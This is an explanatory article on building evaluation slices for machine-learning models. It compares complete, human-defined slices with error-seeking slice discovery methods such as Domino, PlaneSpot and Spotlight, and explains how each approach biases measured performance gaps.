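# Complete and under-performing slices: building evaluation subsets that contain every example of a concept

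## Slices, criteria and completeness

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by running it on a collection of examples whose correct answers they know. The result is often a single figure, such as an accuracy of 90%. A *slice* is a subset of that collection on which they score the model separately, such as the comments that refer to a religion or the photographs taken in snow. Slices are useful because a model can do well on the whole collection but badly on one kind of example within it.

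There are two ways to build a slice. An algorithm can search for groups of similar examples on which the model makes many errors, without being told what to look for. Or a person can name a concept and gather every example that fits it, including those the model handled well. Both methods produce a set of examples and an accuracy, so their results are easy to confuse. If a slice of snowy photographs has an accuracy of 40%, the model may do badly in snow, or the algorithm may have selected mostly the snowy photographs that the model got wrong.

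### What an average leaves out

In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) use census data to train a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They scored it by log loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to the right answer. A perfect model scores zero, and one that assigns even odds to everything scores 0.693. The loss was 0.35 over all 30,000 people, 0.22 among the 10,000 women, 0.41 among the 20,000 men, and 0.56 among the 400 people with doctorates. The loss for people with doctorates is not far from the score for even odds, but 400 people out of 30,000 are too few to move the average much.

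The same thing happens with text. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, tested a toxicity classifier, which flags rude or abusive comments, on 6,000 comments from online discussions. It was right on 93.5% of all the comments, but on only 87.3% of those that crowdworkers had marked as referring to Muslims. Those comments made up 1.2% of the total, or about 70. A slice affects overall accuracy only by its share of the examples multiplied by the difference in accuracy, so bringing these comments up to the average would have raised the overall figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The slice is also too small to measure the gap precisely. The classifier made about nine errors on it where average performance would have produced four or five, although that difference is enough to pass a standard significance test.

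Industry leaderboards rarely report results by subgroup, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). Even if they did, a fixed breakdown could not cover every concept someone might care about. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) therefore argues for tools that let users define and compare slices for their own circumstances.

### The basic terms

The *pool* is the finite set of examples being searched, such as a test set or a month of production logs. The *criterion* is the human-stated concept that determines which examples belong to a slice, such as "comments about Muslims". Because a short phrase doesn't settle every doubtful case, the people applying it need a *membership rule*, a written guide for deciding yes or no on each example. An example that meets the criterion under this rule is a *member*. A *complete slice* contains every member in the pool.

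A toxicity classifier is 90% accurate on a hypothetical pool of 10,000 comments. Under some membership rule, 300 of the comments are about Muslims.

| | Comments | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Members | 300 | 264 | 36 | 88% |
| All other comments | 9,700 | 8,736 | 964 | 90.1% |

The *performance gap* is the model's accuracy on a comparison set minus its accuracy on the slice. Here it is about 2 percentage points, whether the comparison set is the whole pool or only the comments outside the slice. The choice matters more for large slices, because the whole pool includes the slice. If the slice made up half the pool, the gap measured against the whole pool would be half the gap measured against the comments outside the slice.

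In practice nobody starts with the middle row of the table. Someone has to find the 300 members, and two figures describe how well they have done it. *Slice recall* is the share of all members that the constructed slice contains. *Slice precision* is the share of the constructed slice that really are members. Suppose that a search returns 250 comments, of which 240 are about Muslims. Its slice recall is 240 out of 300, or 80%, and its slice precision is 240 out of 250, or 96%. (Developers use the words recall and precision for the toxicity classifier's own verdicts as well. Slice recall and slice precision concern only which comments are in the slice.)

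Precision is much easier to check than recall. A reader who goes through the 250 comments in the slice will notice the 10 that do not belong, but the 60 missing members are among the other 9,750 comments, the *excluded pool*, which the reader has not seen. Recall is not useful alone either, because the full pool of 10,000 comments contains all 300 members and so has a slice recall of 100% but a slice precision of 3%.

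### Proposing a weakness and checking it

Yang and colleagues begin with a developer looking through a toxicity classifier's mistakes. The developer notices that the classifier has flagged a few harmless comments mentioning Muslims as toxic, and suspects that it mishandles text about Muslims in general. The suspicion is realistic. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with about five million queries during 2024, and found that the services tended to flag legitimate content relating to Muslims, as well as to Black, Jewish and LGBTQIA+ people.

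The few mistakes that gave the developer the idea cannot also confirm it, because the developer found them by looking at mistakes. The developer has not seen the other comments about Muslims, which the classifier judged correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore divide the work into two stages: forming a hypothesis about where a model is weak, and validating it on further examples that the hypothesis covers.

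*Slice discovery* automates part of the first stage. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a family of algorithms that take a model and a set of labelled examples and return several subsets, each of which should be a coherent group on which the model does worse than average. The user supplies no criterion. Instead, a person looks at each subset, called an *under-performing cluster*, and tries to describe what its examples have in common. This helps when nobody knows what to suspect, but the description is still a hypothesis. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) lists groups that a search algorithm found in tests of language models, one with an error rate of 95%, and describes them as candidate subgroups, "not confirmed findings".

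Yang and colleagues put the contrast in terms of "under-performing" and "complete" in their paper introducing SemSlicer, a tool that uses a language model to label every example in a pool. They write that slice discovery methods look for under-performing areas "without considering whether these are complete" by the standard of some concept a person would recognise. They regard the two kinds of method as complementary, because discovery supplies hypotheses that complete slices can test.

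More recent discovery methods have kept to the proposing side of this division. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which looks for weaknesses in language models, defines a failure mode as a subset of the model's failures. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cluster only the images that a model got wrong. They judge the clusters by homogeneity instead of completeness, arguing that a broad group can combine failures with different causes, which a developer would want to repair separately. That is reasonable for repair work, but the clusters don't show how often the model fails on the concept. For example, one known trouble spot in their tests is land birds photographed against water. The model classified about 80% of those pictures correctly, which can't be determined from the clustered errors alone.

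*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how far the two views can diverge. It studies a model that answers questions by picking out a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. Asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, the model named the arranger of the 1996 version, whom the passage also mentions. Four of the ten experts in the user study independently suspected that such distractors, names of the same type as the right answer, were a general weakness. The errors seemed to support this, since 192 of them, or 5.7%, fitted the pattern. Wu and colleagues then gathered every question whose passage contained a potential distractor. The model answered 79% of these exactly right, compared with 68% of all questions and 80% of those whose answer was a name, date or similar item, so it was not noticeably worse on passages with distractors. Distractors did cause some of the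 192 errors, since the model switched to the correct answer in about half of the cases when Wu and colleagues replaced the distracting phrase with a meaningless symbol.

The full set is hard to collect. Johnson and colleagues imagine a developer who suspects that a model misses stop signs in snow. The photographs aren't labeled for snow, and looking through every picture of a stop sign is slow. Their own study had 180 hypotheses to check, so they settled for samples of matching images.

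### What complete slices are for

The most direct use of a slice is to check a suspicion about where a model fails. Johnson and colleagues observe that a company that wrongly believes its cars miss stop signs in snow may waste money collecting extra data in snowy regions, or even make the model worse elsewhere.

Fairness comparisons start from a group rather than a suspected failure. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compares a toxicity model's scores on comments that refer to a given group with its scores on all other comments, called the background. One of its measures is how often a randomly chosen toxic comment from the background scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment about the group. If the model gives inflated scores to harmless comments about Muslims, this figure falls. The slice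 must include the harmless comments that the model scored sensibly as well as those it did not, because a slice made up only of false alarms would produce a low figure even for a fair model.

Regression tests check whether a new version of a system has become worse at something the old version could do. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) explains that systems built on language models need slices for this purpose because one failed example is weak evidence of a fault, and the score on the whole test suite is too coarse to show which behaviour has become worse. Its slices group related tests that the old version mostly passed or mostly failed, so that a team can run a few tests from each slice instead of all of them. This saves computing time, but it selects tests by their outcome. A team that wants to know whether an update has harmed the treatment of comments about Muslims needs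 the passes and the failures together, because the new version cannot do worse than the old one on a slice that contains only the old version's errors.

To monitor a slice, developers apply the same membership rule to each new batch of production logs and track the model's accuracy over time. Steady slice recall matters almost as much as high recall, because if the search finds the easy members in March and the difficult ones in April, measured accuracy will fall even if the model hasn't changed.

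Slices also guide data collection by showing which kinds of example are scarce and which ones the model gets wrong. In the pool of 10,000 comments, a search with a slice recall of 20% would find only 60 of the 300 comments about Muslims, and a team might look for more because it had undercounted those it already had.

### Complete with respect to a pool and a rule

A complete slice contains every example in the pool it is drawn from, and pools are often narrower than their names suggest. Yang and colleagues took their comments from Civil Comments, which *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) describes as a dataset of around 2 million comments that readers left on independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. Borkan and colleagues, who released the dataset with labels, had people label some 1.8 million comments for toxicity but only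 450,000 for the identities they refer to. They used models to preselect some of the 450,000 so that labellers would often see references to identity. A slice could contain every comment about Muslims in this material and still have none in Arabic or from after 2017.

The pool from which a slice is drawn can change whether a model appears to under-perform on it. Yang and colleagues also built a Muslim slice from HateCheck, a suite of test sentences that researchers wrote to probe hate speech detectors. The model scored 78.3% on this slice and 69.4% on the whole suite, whereas on Civil Comments it did worse on the Muslim slice than overall. The two datasets pose somewhat different tasks, so the pool may not be the only reason for the reversal. Still, neither result can be generalized to all comments about Muslims.

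*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows more clearly how much hate speech varies around the world. People labeled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day, across eight languages and four countries. Attacks on religious groups, mostly Muslims, made up 41% of the hate speech in the Indian sample and did not occur in the Kenyan sample. Publicly available detectors reached an average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks hateful posts above the rest) of 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of that fall occurred because average precision drops when hateful posts are rare, and only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. But the detectors also did better where the main targets in academic datasets more closely matched those people actually attacked, with a correlation of 0.76.

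The membership rule matters just as much. A search for the words "muslim" and "islam" misses comments about Saudi Arabia or Turkey, and Yang and colleagues quote one that deplores Turkey's direction under its ruling party, the AKP. Whether that comment counts as being about Muslims depends on the rule. Two teams could search the same 10,000 comments, apply different rules correctly, and each finish with a complete slice. Suppose the first team finds the 300 members described above, and the second team's broader rule adds 100 more, of which the classifier gets 96 right. The second slice then has an accuracy of 360 out of 400, or 90%, the same as the pool's.

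## How error-seeking clustering chooses its examples

A slice discovery algorithm groups examples partly by their content and partly by how the model performed on them, without the kind of membership rule that both of those teams started with. Because the model's mistakes affect which examples are grouped together, an under-performing cluster usually contains only part of a concept.

### Domino, step by step

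*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) embeds the examples, clusters them and describes the clusters in words. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents an example, so that similar examples lie close together. For photographs, Domino takes its embeddings from CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts to place an image near words that describe it. This link to language should help the clusters match concepts that people recognise.

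The clustering step uses a mixture model, which treats the data as if every example had come from one of several hidden groups, called components. For each component, Domino estimates its share of the data, the region of embedding space where its examples lie, the mix of correct labels among them and the mix of the model's predictions. It looks for the estimates that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(j)\;P(z_i\mid j)\;P(y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}\;P(\hat y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}$$

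Here $n$ is the number of examples and $k$ is the number of components. The $i$-th example has embedding $z_i$, correct label $y_i$ and model prediction $\hat y_i$. $P(j)$ is component $j$'s share of the data, and the other three factors are the probabilities of that embedding, label and prediction within the component.

The exponent $\gamma$ (gamma) sets how much weight Domino gives to labels and predictions when it groups examples. At zero, Domino would group them by content alone. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10. They advise users to lower it when the clusters look incoherent and to raise it when the model does not under-perform on those clusters.

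Setting $\gamma=10$ strongly separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that two components both consist of harmless comments about Muslims, and that a toxicity classifier wrongly flags 60% of the comments in the first and 2.4% of those in the second. If the classifier judges a new harmless comment correctly, that result has a probability of 0.4 in the first component and 0.976 in the second. With $\gamma=1$, it favours the second component by a factor of 2.4. With $\gamma=10$, the factor is about 7,500, so the comment will join the first component only if its embedding fits far better there.

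Domino starts fitting by assigning each component to one combination of label and prediction, such as harmless comments that the model called toxic. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried starting from the embeddings alone, but the clusters mixed false alarms with correct detections. The finished model has 25 components, some full of mistakes and others full of correct answers. Domino ranks them by how far the mix of predictions differs from the mix of labels, and returns only the top few.

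To describe a cluster, Domino averages the cluster's embeddings, subtracts the average embedding for its most common class, and finds the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. In tests on photographs with a known weak spot, the top phrase correctly described the weak spot in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of weakness.

### PlaneSpot and Spotlight

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces a simpler method called PlaneSpot. It handles one class of image at a time and uses the tested model's embeddings, which are the numbers in the last layer before the output. PlaneSpot compresses each image's embedding to two numbers. It adds a third number, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight, and clusters the images using all three. It then ranks the clusters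 by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

In tuning runs on models with known weaknesses, PlaneSpot found 57% of the weaknesses when the third number had a weight of zero and 95% when the weight was 0.025. The third number also separates images with similar content when the model is confident about one and wrong about the other. Even with a weight of zero, the clustering still has some information about the model's prediction, because the model computes its confidence from the same embeddings.

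Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, describe, does not divide the whole pool into groups. It searches the model's embedding space for one region at a time where the average loss, or penalty for poor predictions, is as high as possible. Each example receives a weight $k_i$ that falls from 1 at the centre of the region to 0 at its edge. The algorithm moves the centre and adjusts the width to maximise

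$$\sum_i \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}\,\ell_i \qquad\text{while keeping}\qquad \sum_i k_i \ge S$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $S$ is a minimum size. Without the minimum, the best region would contain just the single worst example. To find another region, the algorithm reduces the losses of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

Spotlight weights each example only by where it lies, so it can't pick out errors one by one as Domino can. It avoids examples the model handles well by moving or shrinking the region. The region's minimum size doesn't depend on the size of any concept. d'Eon and colleagues set it to 2% of the data for images and 5% for everything else. In the pool of 10,000 comments, 5% is 500, so a region would have to include at least 200 comments that are not about Muslims, even if it contained all 300 that are.

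### Why such a cluster leaves members out

Suppose one of these methods returns a cluster of 50 comments from that pool. All 50 are about Muslims, and the classifier got 30 of them wrong.

| | Comments | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Members outside the cluster | 250 | 244 | 6 | 97.6% |
| All members | 300 | 264 | 36 | 88% |

The cluster is coherent: every comment in it fits one description, so its slice precision is 100%. But its slice recall is only 17%. It contains 83% of the classifier's errors on the concept and 8% of its correct answers. A developer who mistook the cluster for the whole concept would report a performance gap of 50 percentage points against the pool, when the real gap is 2. Reading the 50 comments would not reveal the mistake, because every one of them is an example of the concept.

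Adding the other 250 members would lower the cluster's score under all three methods. PlaneSpot ranks clusters by error rate times number of errors, so the score would fall from 18 (0.6 × 30) to 4.3 (0.12 × 36). If all the errors are false alarms, Domino's measure of the difference between predictions and labels would fall from 1.2 to 0.24. Spotlight maximises average loss, and adding members that the model handles well would lower it. None of the methods penalises a cluster for leaving out members, and they couldn't identify the missing members without a criterion for membership.

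Plumb and colleagues give an extreme version of the problem. A classifier correctly classifies 90% of the photographs that show zebras with people. A discovery method returns only the other 10%, so the user concludes that the classifier always fails on such photographs.

A cluster that leaves out some members of a concept can also suggest the wrong concept. Plumb and colleagues point to published examples of Domino's output in which the models were known to underperform on people wearing glasses, people with brown hair and smiling people. But the clusters showed men wearing glasses, women with brown hair and smiling women, so a user could easily have concluded that the models were biased by gender.

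### Searching over recorded attributes

An algorithm can look for weak spots without splitting up concepts if each candidate slice contains every example with some recorded attribute. Slice Finder, which Chung and colleagues tested on census data, works this way. It starts with single conditions such as Sex = Female, then tries combinations such as men in Germany. The slice Sex = Female contains every woman in the pool, however well the model predicted her income. Slice Finder can discard the whole slice, but it can't raise the slice's score by removing the women the model got right.

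The system also favors broad slices. It sorts them by fewest conditions, then by largest size, and does not divide a slice further once it has found a problem there. Its first result on the census data was married people, who made up 14,065 of about 30,000 records.

FreaAI (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021), a similar tool from IBM, uses the model's errors to choose its slices. For a numerical attribute such as age, it narrows a range step by step and notes where accuracy drops. It can also train a decision tree to predict which records the model got wrong, and take the ranges from the tree's branches. In another version of the census data, FreaAI found that the model was 80% accurate on people aged 33 to 64, compared with 85% overall. Accuracy was 67% for the 141 people in one class of employment who worked 40 to 43 hours a week.

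Each of these slices contains every record in its range, so it is complete under a rule that states the range. But FreaAI chose 43 hours as a limit based on where the errors fell. Someone interested in full-time work would include people who worked 45 hours, and might get a different accuracy. Slice Finder avoids this by dividing numerical attributes into ranges before it examines the model's errors.

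Neither tool can test an attribute that nobody recorded. If a table of photographs has no column for snow, the tools can't produce a slice of snowy photographs. Slices also miss examples that were recorded incorrectly, so a woman entered as male is missing from Sex = Female. Ackerman and colleagues recommend that testers add attributes by hand, because FreaAI can find only "issues for which data exists".

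### The worst of many candidates

Even complete slices can mislead when an algorithm tries many and reports the worst. For example, if a classifier is truly 90% accurate on the kind of comment in each of 100 separate groups of 50, the groups will average five errors each. But by chance, the worst group will typically contain about 11, for an apparent accuracy of 78%. On another 50 comments of the same kind, accuracy would probably return to around 90%.

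Significance tests help to screen out such accidents. Slice Finder uses Welch's t-test, which compares the average loss on a slice with the average on all other examples:

$$t=\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{v_1}{n_1}+\dfrac{v_2}{n_2}}}$$

Here $m$ is the average loss, $v$ the variance of the individual losses and $n$ the number of examples. Subscript 1 refers to the slice and subscript 2 to everything outside it. A large $t$ means chance is unlikely to explain the difference in average loss. But in a very large slice, even a trivial difference can pass the test, so Slice Finder also requires a minimum *effect size*, which compares the difference with the typical spread of individual losses.

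To test a slice, FreaAI calculates how often a random draw of the same number of records would contain as few correct answers. In one set of 300 loan records, the model was right on 230. One slice of 21 records had 14 correct answers, while a random draw of 21 would contain about 16. A random draw would contain 14 or fewer 19% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold, so FreaAI does not report the slice. It would have reported the slice if 12 or fewer answers had been correct.

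The 5% threshold applies to a single test. Chung and colleagues calculate that eight independent such tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and a slice search may run hundreds. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. That makes real problems hard to detect when there are many candidates, and the user must know the number of tests in advance. Slice Finder instead uses alpha-investing, which starts with an allowance for error, uses some of it on each test, and adds to it whenever it finds a significant slice. This limits the expected number of false discoveries to a chosen fraction of the expected total number of discoveries.

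Ackerman and colleagues leave this correction to later work. In one experiment on frog-call recordings, decision trees proposed 2,332 candidate slices, and 1,640 passed the test. Without the correction, about 117 would pass by chance even if the model had no weak spots, and probably more, because FreaAI had already selected the candidates for low accuracy.

A corrected test can provide evidence of a gap, but the estimate of its size is still too high if the developer used the same examples to select the slice and to score it. Scoring the slice on examples that were not used in the search avoids this problem. This is easy for the slice of people working 40 to 43 hours, because the developer can apply the same limits to new records.

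Eyuboglu and colleagues fit Domino's clusters on one set of examples and apply them to another, but Domino assigns each new example to a cluster using its label and the model's prediction as well as its embedding. A new comment is therefore more likely to enter the error-heavy cluster if the classifier got it wrong, so the cluster's accuracy will stay low on fresh data too. Spotlight doesn't have this problem, because whether an example falls in its region depends only on the example's embedding, although the region may still not match any concept.

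Plumb and colleagues propose having a user look at a cluster and describe it, for example as "zebras outside". The researchers then measure accuracy on a new sample of images that match the description. Johnson and colleagues later used this approach in their user study of Domino and PlaneSpot.

### How researchers grade discovery methods

To compare discovery methods, researchers need models with known weak spots, so they usually create them. For example, in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues selected photographs of celebrities so that eyeglasses and neckties tended to appear together, then trained a model to detect neckties. The model correctly classified 99.1% of people without ties, but only about half of the people without ties who were wearing glasses. Domino then returned a cluster of 69 images.

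They graded the cluster by *precision at 10*, the share of its ten highest-ranked examples that belong to the known weak spot. All ten showed people with glasses and no tie, so the score was 100%. The score did not depend on the other 59 images in the cluster or on any images that Domino had missed. The cluster of 50 comments about Muslims would also score 100%, and so would a cluster of just ten such comments, although its slice recall would be 3%. Even by this measure, Domino identified only 36% of the weak spots across 1,235 tests of this kind, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

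Plumb and colleagues added a requirement for recall. For each weak spot, they selected the clusters in which at least 80% of the images belonged to it. A method counted as finding the weak spot only if those clusters together contained at least 80% of the weak spot's images. On synthetic pictures of simple shapes, PlaneSpot found 88% of the weak spots, Spotlight 79% and Domino 64%. On real photographs, with both thresholds lowered to 50%, PlaneSpot found 48%, Spotlight 14% and Domino 38%.

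Error-seeking clusters can be nearly complete on synthetic pictures, but those results don't show how many correctly handled members a method would miss. Plumb and colleagues created the weak spots by giving every matching training image the wrong label, and the models then failed on almost all such images. The weak spots therefore contained almost no images that the models got right, whereas the concept in the running example has 264.

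CB-SLICE (Konforti et al., 2026) works on models that first predict which concepts from a list, such as a medium-sized bird or a lake, appear in an image, and then predict the class from those concepts. It identifies the concepts that most influence the model's wrong answers and groups the misclassified images by the model's scores for those concepts.

Konforti and colleagues report precision at 10 and a second metric, *matched ground-truth group frequency*, or MGF. For each known weak spot, they take the cluster with the best precision at 10 and compute the fraction of its images that belong to the weak spot. MGF is the average of these fractions over all the weak spots, so it measures slice precision over the whole cluster. They do not report slice recall, the fraction of the weak spot's images that are in the cluster.

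CB-SLICE was compared with several other methods, including GEORGE, which clusters each class separately, and HiBug2, which tries every combination of up to three recorded concepts and keeps those with below-average accuracy. The table shows results for two of the four datasets, Waterbirds and MetaShift, from models that learned concepts and classes together. Waterbirds contains land and water birds against land and water backgrounds, and MetaShift contains cats and dogs indoors and outdoors.

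| Method | Waterbirds, precision at 10 | Waterbirds, MGF | MetaShift, precision at 10 | MetaShift, MGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Domino | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| GEORGE | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Spotlight | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

CB-SLICE led on both metrics in all four datasets, except that it virtually tied with GEORGE on precision at 10 in another version of the MetaShift test. The top ten examples can overstate how much of a cluster belongs to the weak spot. In Domino's MetaShift results, 86% of the top ten belonged to it, compared with 40% of the whole cluster.

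Part of CB-SLICE's lead comes from clustering only errors. In Waterbirds, the two weak spots are land birds on water and water birds on land, which make up 155 and 44 of the 3,696 images searched. The accuracies that Konforti and colleagues report imply about 95 errors, of which 30 and 16 fall in those groups. A random sample of errors would have an expected MGF of about 0.24, as high as Domino's, compared with about 0.03 for a random sample of all the images. Domino and GEORGE also had only four clusters each, because Konforti and colleagues chose the number with a general-purpose formula. Those clusters averaged 924 images, so a typical one could not consist mainly of either weak spot.

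The same design limits CB-SLICE's slice recall. Its clusters can contain at most about 19% of the land birds on water, because the model classified the rest correctly. HiBug2's slices contain every image with the recorded combination of concepts, but this doesn't raise its score on either metric.

### What the clusters are good for

These methods are much easier to defend as a source of hypotheses. d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on 20,000 Amazon reviews, using a popular model that classifies text as positive or negative. The first region it found contained Spanish reviews, which the model consistently classified as negative because it had trained only on English. The data had no column for language, so Slice Finder could not have tested for it, and a developer listing likely problems might not have thought of Spanish. Sorting the reviews by loss would not have helped either, because in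 almost all of the highest-loss reviews the star rating contradicted the text. d'Eon and colleagues noticed the Spanish by listing words that were unusually common in the region, which they could do whether or not Spotlight had found every Spanish review.

Eyuboglu and colleagues applied Domino to a standard image classifier that they wanted to use to collect pictures of cars. The classifier made 155 mistakes on 50,000 images, and looking through the mistakes by hand was slow and revealed no clear pattern. Domino's descriptions of one cluster of 15 images suggested that the classifier failed on photographs taken from inside a car. Other clusters showed racing cars and police vehicles, and one seemed to have no common theme.

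A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because Domino missed more than 60% of the weak spots in its own tests. Eyuboglu and colleagues worry that such tools could give developers "a false sense of security" and urge them to keep running standard evaluations on accurately labelled, representative test sets.

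## Testing a suspected weakness on fresh matching examples

Johnson and colleagues asked participants in a user study to describe clusters from Domino and PlaneSpot, as well as random sets of errors. They then tested these descriptions as hypotheses on samples of matching photographs, and confirmed about half of those they could test. Their appendix shows how much that fraction depends on which matching examples a search finds.

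### 180 hypotheses about one model

The model in the study detects objects in photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes containing 91 types of object. Johnson and colleagues did not plant any weak spots in it. They chose five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and, for each, took every test photograph that contained it. They counted a photograph as an error if the model missed the object.

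For each object, Domino and PlaneSpot each returned four clusters, and a third procedure drew four random sets of errors, making 60 sets. Fifteen computer science students looked at 12 sets each, without knowing which method had produced them. They saw 20 photographs from each set, with the errors outlined in red. They wrote one description that fitted as many of the 20 as possible, and marked the photographs that fitted it. Three students described each set, giving 180 hypotheses.

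Each hypothesis was that the model under-performs on some group $\Phi$ within the full set $D$ of photographs of the object. With $D$ as the comparison set, the performance gap is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(f,\Phi)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}1(f(x)=y)\;-\;\frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{(x,y)\in \Phi}1(f(x)=y)$$

where $1(f(x)=y)$ is 1 if the model $f$ is right about photograph $x$ and 0 if it is wrong. Johnson and colleagues called a hypothesis correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points.

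The second term, the accuracy on the group, requires the complete slice, which they did not have, so they used CLIP to rank the photographs by similarity to each description, looked through the first 80, and kept up to 40 that matched. They wrote rules for what counted as a match. For "a photo of people feeding a giraffe", a person had to be in the picture, and either the person or the giraffe had to be holding food. The labellers did not know which method had led to the hypothesis or how the model had done on the photographs. They found fewer than 15 matches for 44 hypotheses, so they tested the other 136.

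Of these, 70 (51%) were correct. The rate was 73% for hypotheses based on Domino's clusters, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The 35% is a useful baseline for how often people can find a large weakness by reading unsorted mistakes.

Coherence, measured by how many of a cluster's 20 photographs students marked as fitting their description, was a poor predictor of whether a hypothesis was correct. On average, about 13 photographs fitted, compared with 9 in a random set. Among the cluster-based hypotheses, the number of fitting photographs had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the performance gap and 0.06 with whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 photographs fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, about the same as the 61% for all cluster-based hypotheses. With only about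 85 hypotheses, a correlation as high as 0.27 would still be compatible with the data, and errors in measuring the gaps could hide a relationship. Even so, coherence can't replace the test, because 40% of the most coherent descriptions failed it.

The students often disagreed about what a cluster showed. All three described the same group for only 25% of the clusters from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three described different groups for 30%. One cluster that all three described the same way showed broccoli on pizza. In a pilot study, participants who could write freely often combined two groups, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with another striped animal. The final instructions allowed only one group per description.

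### How the search changed the result

Johnson and colleagues compared each group with the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked closest to a plain prompt such as "a photo of broccoli", rather than with all photographs of the object. The model's accuracy on those 100 was often far from its accuracy on the full set.

| Object | Accuracy on the 100 nearest photographs | Accuracy on all photographs |
|---|---|---|
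| Airplane | 88% | 76% |
| Train | 81% | 73% |
| Giraffe | 98% | 83% |
| Skis | 62% | 74% |
| Broccoli | 88% | 58% |

All 100 of the broccoli photographs contain broccoli, but they make the model look 30 percentage points better than it is. Johnson and colleagues suspect that CLIP ranks clear, unobstructed views first and that these are also easy for the model. The ski photographs make the model look worse than it is. Someone who judged the model by the 100 nearest photographs would conclude that it is much better at broccoli than at skis, when it is actually much worse.

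They used these samples for comparison because the search for matching photographs probably has a similar bias, which subtraction might cancel out. That works only if the bias is equally strong in both samples. The choice of comparison sample can also determine whether a hypothesis counts as correct. Suppose the model detects broccoli in 50% of the photographs that match some description. The gap is 38 points against the 100 nearest photographs, so the hypothesis counts as correct, but only 8 points against all photographs of broccoli, so it does not. For skis, the same 50% would give gaps of 12 and 24 points, so the hypothesis would count as correct only against the full set.

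The search method also affected the results. CLIP treats a prompt largely as a bag of words, so if every photograph in the pool contains a giraffe, a search for giraffes with zebras may return especially clear giraffes and no zebras. Johnson and colleagues also tried what they call contrastive retrieval, which ranks each photograph by how much better it fits "a photo of a giraffe with zebras" than "a photo of a giraffe". They compared the two methods on five descriptions, one for each object, and labelled the first 80 results of each search. The description matched 48% of the results from the ordinary search and 75% of those from contrastive retrieval.

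The model detected the object in 47% of the matching photographs from the ordinary search, but in only 30% of those from the contrastive search. Labellers had confirmed that every photograph matched, so both samples had a slice precision of 100%. They differed in which members they left out, and this changed the measured accuracy by 17 points, almost as much as the threshold for counting a hypothesis as correct. The contrastive search found more members, but Johnson and colleagues warn that it may favour unusual, difficult photographs and so underestimate the model's accuracy.

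They then repeated the main analysis in two other ways. The table shows the share of hypotheses that were correct under each approach.

| Source of the hypothesis | Ordinary search, compared with 100 nearest | Ordinary search, compared with all photographs | Contrastive search, compared with all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
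| All hypotheses | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The order of the three sources is the same in every column, so we can be fairly confident that Domino helps more than random errors. The overall success rate is uncertain. The second column is probably too low because the ordinary search tends to find easy members, and the third is probably too high because its members tend to be hard.

The contrastive search also found at least 15 matches for 160 of the 180 hypotheses. So the pool had enough examples for at least 24 hypotheses that had seemed to have too few because the ordinary search had missed examples.

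### What the study shows about complete slices

Yang and colleagues cite this work for the claim that models that under-perform on a discovered cluster "often do not under-perform on what would be a complete slice". The study makes that claim plausible but doesn't measure it, because Johnson and colleagues didn't have a complete slice for any of the 180 hypotheses. They describe their gaps as approximations.

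A hypothesis can also fail their test even when the model has a real weakness. In the toxicity example from Yang and colleagues, the classifier was 6 percentage points less accurate on comments about Muslims than overall. A developer might well want to fix that, but the hypothesis would count as incorrect because the gap is smaller than the 20-point threshold. Some of the failed hypotheses may describe groups with gaps of that size.

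The samples are too small to distinguish such cases reliably. If the true accuracy on a group is 70%, an estimate from a random sample of 40 photographs is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction, and one from 15 photographs by about 23 points. These samples were also not random, so the search adds bias.

The matching photographs were also not entirely fresh. They came from the same test set that Domino and PlaneSpot had clustered, and Johnson and colleagues do not describe removing the 20 photographs that a student had already seen. Any errors among those 20 could have counted twice in favour of the hypothesis.

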